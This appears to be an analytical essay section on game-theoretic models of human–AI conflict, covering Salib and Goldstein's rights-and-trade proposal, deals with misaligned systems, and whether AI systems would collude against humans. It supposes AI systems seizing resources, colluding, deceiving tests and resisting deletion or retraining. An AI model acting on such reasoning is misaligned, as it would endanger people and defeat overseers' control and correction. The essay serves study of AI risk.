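| The AI system leaves humans alone | 0 for the AI system, 5,000 for humans | 3,000 each |

Salib and Goldstein model the situation between humans and AI systems as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does. They assume that each side would try to disempower the other permanently, because a limited attack would invite retaliation. The result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better.

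Suppose this model also includes a common enemy that can take half of what anyone has left after a fight, but cannot harm humans and an AI system that are at peace with each other. Attacking a peaceful partner is then worth only 2,500, less than the 3,000 from leaving it alone, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If the enemy weakens until it can take less than 40%, attacking is again worth more than leaving the partner alone. An alliance with nothing else to support it would therefore become unsafe before the enemy had disappeared.

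### Legal rights and trade

Humans and AI systems cannot solve the problem by signing a contract not to attack each other, because if either side's attack succeeded, there might be no court left to enforce the contract.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a basic right not to be deleted or retrained would also do little to prevent conflict. In one version of their model, humans make the AI system work for them but treat it well enough that obeying is worth 1,500 to it, compared with 1,000 from rebelling. Humans get 3,500, so both sides prefer this to a war. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the arrangement would fail, because humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to prevent a rebellion. That would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the system alone. Humans would also give something up by granting the right, so they would be tempted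 to withdraw it later.

Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goal. Courts can enforce small deals like this, and both sides gain from them. In their model, each round of trade is worth 3 units to each side, and an attack ends trade permanently. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 units from trade, more than it could get by attacking.

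Their calculation leaves out the possibility that trade will stop for some other reason. If trade continues after each round with probability p, it is worth 3/(1 − p) on average, which exceeds 5,000 only if p is above 99.94%. This condition is easier to meet if the rounds are short. With ten rounds a day, each side would need to expect trade to last about 167 days on average.

Making trade worth slightly more than an attack is still not enough, because a side that trades with an attacker gets nothing. For the model's payoffs, the table shows how likely one side must be to trade before trading is worthwhile for the other.

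| Value of continued trade to each side | Required chance that the other side trades |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |
| 50,000 | 2% |

The two sides can keep the peace with little trust if trade is very valuable, but as its expected value falls towards 5,000, each needs to be almost certain that the other will keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, while humans can still control AI systems and could take everything the systems produce. Giving up that income would be a more convincing sign of peaceful intentions than a promise.

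Trade, unlike a shared threat, gives both sides a reason for peace that can continue after the enemy has gone. Many wartime alliances lacked such a reason. The proposal provides one, but only for as long as humans have something to sell.

### How long humans would have something to sell

An AI system that is better than people at everything might still hire them. Salib and Goldstein compare it to a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer is better off hiring the accountant, because doing the taxes herself would lose her $500 of legal work. This is comparative advantage, and it can persist however good the lawyer becomes.

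The lawyer is short of time, but an AI system can copy itself and do many things at once, so it is more likely to run short of chips or energy. If chips are scarce, the system may pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use its computing power for other work. People don't need specialised chips to live, so hiring them uses few chips. But if energy is scarce, people compete with the system for it just by staying alive. Salib and Goldstein accept that the system might then prefer to seize the world's power production.

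Filan (2025) raised two further problems in *44*, an interview with Salib. A person can have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to buy food, and explaining a job to a human might take more effort than doing it. Salib agreed that either could happen.

Trade could also make AI systems powerful enough to stop needing it. Filan objected that if both sides foresee this, humans have a reason to attack before it happens, and the AI system has a reason to attack before they do. Cooperation between two towns that know when the last raid will come breaks down for the same reason. Salib replied that people should be "medium worried", because trade keeps the peace only if both sides think it might continue indefinitely. Peace may therefore be more likely to last if neither side finds out how long human labour will stay valuable.

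Salib and Goldstein would pair the rights with duties. Courts could punish AI systems that improved their own abilities without human oversight or bought weapons or political influence. Because a violation might do no immediate harm, the penalty would depend on how much it helped the system escape control. AI systems would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. Humans could also preserve their ability to do damage, for example with a mechanism that would cripple advanced chip production after an AI attack. These measures seem most likely to work while AI systems are still weak, and it is unclear who would enforce them against a system that could defeat the police.

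According to Salib and Goldstein, giving AI systems rights cannot make war more likely in their model, because war is practically certain without those rights. At worst, rights would delay the war and make it more destructive by giving the AI system time to grow. That conclusion depends on the assumption that war is the default. If people could otherwise have kept control of a system, letting it build up wealth might cause a war. Salib and Goldstein think that rights would make little difference to systems weak enough to control, but they concede that it will be hard to know when more powerful ones are about to arrive.

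The model also treats all humans as one player. In practice, the company that owns a misaligned system would gain by replacing it, while everyone would share the risk of retaliation. A company might therefore start a conflict that humans as a whole would rather avoid.

### Deals with individual systems

*Consider granting AIs freedom* proposes giving AI systems the autonomy they explicitly ask for and eventually many of the rights of adult humans. It acknowledges that doing this in response to signs of misalignment looks risky. *Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partly misaligned AI systems, starts with a more limited step by giving a system a way to reveal its goals and negotiate without being deleted for it.

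In one example, an AI system thinks it has a 20% chance of taking over the world. It tells its developers and offers not to try in exchange for 20% of the available resources. The developers then reveal defences that reduce its chance to 5%, and its share falls accordingly. A system that cared only about its average result would be indifferent between a 20% chance of everything and a certain 20%, so it would prefer a deal only if the deal also avoided some loss. If the system's chance were still 20% and a fight would destroy a tenth of the resources, it could expect 18% from fighting and humans 72%. Any split that gave the system between 18% and 28% would then leave both better off.

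How much humans must offer also depends on what the system would do with more resources. A system that gains little from extra resources once it has a modest amount would accept a small, guaranteed share rather than risk fighting for more. A system that wants unlimited resources would want a share close to what it could expect to get by fighting. *Agenda* points out that better alignment and security reduce what a system can achieve alone, so humans can offer less.

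Both sides would be afraid to disclose anything. An AI system that admits to being misaligned gives its developers a reason to delete it, and developers who describe their defences may help it defeat them. *Agenda* suggests that each side appoint a trusted AI delegate. The delegates would negotiate in a secure setting and publish only the result, and their memories would then be erased. An independent trust could hold an AI system's payment and look after its interests later.

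None of this forces the parties to keep the deal. *Agenda* recommends starting with small agreements, so that a developer has a reputation to lose, and putting assets beyond the developer's control. These steps could work for a modest payment, but no company can promise a large share of the world's future resources. A system may also threaten harm just to get paid for not causing it. Rewarding such threats would produce more of them, a problem the proposal leaves unsolved.

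### Humans as the common threat

Suppose several companies build AI systems of roughly equal ability, and none reliably shares human goals. The systems' goals probably differ from each other's too, so humans might hope to play them off against one another. Sceptics argue that the systems would ally against humans instead.

Some versions of the argument depend on AI systems having unusual abilities. Very capable systems might reason so similarly that each could predict what the others would do and coordinate without discussing it. They might also check each other's goals and jointly build a successor that pursued a weighted mixture of those goals. Humans could not take part in either arrangement if they could neither reason in the same way nor verify a system's goals.

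A simpler version of the argument relies on a familiar pattern in which powerful rivals cooperate at the expense of the weak. Oligarchs who hate each other still exploit the same population, and rival empires have divided up other people's land. The proposed explanation is that powerful parties negotiate with each other more often and more easily than with the weak. They can protect their own interests each time they meet, and the weak are not there to do the same.

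Suppose two hostile industrial nations arrive in a small tribe's territory. The tribe's leader offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The nation likes the offer, but before it next meets the tribe, it talks with its rival many times about borders and trade, and hints at the offer to gain an advantage. The rival becomes suspicious, so the trap is less likely to work and the tribe's help is worth less. The rival then makes a better offer, and the two nations settle at the tribe's expense. They do so because they have more to exchange with each other and can exchange it faster, even though neither trusts or likes the other.

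According to this argument, humans are in the tribe's position because AI systems could exchange proposals much faster than people can follow. The systems would not need similar values to cooperate. If their goals are unrelated, those goals are not exactly opposed, and each system may care more about surviving the human threat now than about which of them wins later.

The historical comparison supports only part of this argument. Colonial powers also fought each other, and the peoples they encountered sometimes did better by choosing the right ally. Sceptics can reply that even well-chosen alliances rarely left those peoples better off than before. But this doesn't show that the colonial powers joined forces, because a people can lose badly to several empires that are competing with each other.

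It is also unclear why AI systems should see humans as a special category. If a system has unusual goals, they differ from the goals of every other AI system as well as from those of humans. Coalitions might then form between the parties with the most to offer each other, with humans and AI systems on both sides.

### Why the AI systems might not combine

A misaligned system could side with a group of humans by telling them what the other AI systems were planning. Humans can make it an explicit offer and back that offer with courts and contracts. AI systems plotting to seize power would be breaking the law and deceiving people, which would make their promises to each other less believable. Revolutionaries have often turned on one another after overthrowing the institutions that might have settled their disputes.

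Humans might not make a good enough offer, because they may be unwilling to promise much or unable to agree on who should promise it. If the systems are much more capable than people, humans may also struggle to tell an honest informer from one that is framing its rivals. The sceptics expect AI systems to get better at making deals as they grow more capable, while human institutions may not improve.

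The engineer Eric Drexler doubts that AI systems would collude. He argues that people can use many systems with different training, knowledge and tasks, and give each one a limited job instead of a lasting role alongside the others. The systems would then have little shared history on which to build trust, and a single honest answer could expose a joint deception. If a plot requires every system to stay silent, and each has an independent 5% chance of informing humans, ten systems would all stay silent about 60% of the time, and fifty about 8% of the time. The argument is weaker for copies of one model, which are likely to make the same choice, and for agents that keep memories and work together for long periods.

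The AI systems would also have to consider what happens after they win. They would face the commitment problem again, because they would have removed the people and courts that might have restrained them, and each would risk another growing faster or striking first. They might reduce the danger by leaving each system in control of something the others need, or by building the joint successor. If a war between two equal systems would destroy a fifth of the resources, each could expect 40% from fighting and 50% from a successor that served both goals equally. But each would have a reason to tilt the successor towards its own goal while they were building it.

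An AI system with nothing to lose may join an alliance even if it fears its partners. If humans are certain to delete it, an alliance with a 50% chance of defeating them, followed by a 10% chance of surviving the partners, is worth 5% of the resources on average, which is better than nothing. A believable human offer of 6% would be better still. Humans can therefore influence how strong the common threat is, much as the English government did when it made overtures to the religious groups that opposed it. This is also why Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have something to lose.

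If humans have a power of 3, their AI ally 4 and a hostile AI system 5, the allies could destroy the enemy together, but the AI ally could then remove the humans. The humans are therefore safer if the enemy survives. If humans have a power of 5 and two rival AI systems have 3 and 4, the weaker system needs humans to protect it from the stronger one, so it should refuse to help remove them. If the two AI systems have a power of 4 each, they can defeat the humans, and neither can then overpower the other. Humans would thus have more to fear from evenly matched rival systems, at least while those systems' powers stayed fixed and fighting destroyed little.

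### How AI systems differ from states

An AI system with enough chips can run thousands of copies of itself, far faster than a state could raise a second army. Copies with identical goals have little to fight over after a victory, so an alliance among them could last where one between different systems would not. Copying also makes any balance of power less reliable, because a weak ally may quickly become the strongest. This mostly works against humans, who cannot copy themselves, but it does let them test copies of an AI ally in many simulated situations, including some in which the threat has ended. The tests will mislead them if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test.

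Rapid changes in power make lasting cooperation harder in both arrangements. Powell's work on war implies that a gradual shift is safer than a sudden one, but an AI system's abilities might double between two rounds of negotiation. Rival AI systems that improve at different rates have the same reason to attack each other early as humans and AI systems do. According to Mohseni, Goldstein has argued elsewhere that commitment problems and information failures are both unusually likely between humans and AI.

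Code that others can inspect could have the opposite effect. If one system could read another's program and confirm that it would keep a promise, the two might make commitments that no government can. Reading a current language model's code does not allow this, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that people only partly understand. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that agents built on language models might instead commit themselves to shared values, but it treats detecting false claims to such values as an unsolved problem. Better inspection would help humans trust an AI ally, but the ally could not inspect humans and would still have to rely on their laws and reputation. AI systems could inspect each other, which favours an alliance that leaves humans out.

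Humans can change an AI system's values through training, which a state cannot do to an ally. Successful retraining could remove the disagreement that makes an alliance fragile, and this is probably the greatest advantage humans have over wartime governments. But the ability to retrain systems also makes humans dangerous to any system that aims to keep its present goals, which gives systems with different goals a shared threat. A retrained system may also not keep the promises its earlier version made, so its other allies would have to trust whoever controls the training as well as the system.

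Developers would also have to keep its values from drifting back. In Mohseni's model, if AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, aligned systems remain common only while something reliably punishes or removes the others. Developers can do this now by retiring a model, and customers by no longer using it. Mohseni notes that the best-known lasting relationships between very unequal organisms are unbalanced. In domestication, for instance, one partner has great influence over how the other reproduces. Humans currently have that kind of influence over AI systems, but an alliance that relied on it would be at risk if the systems began to train their own successors.
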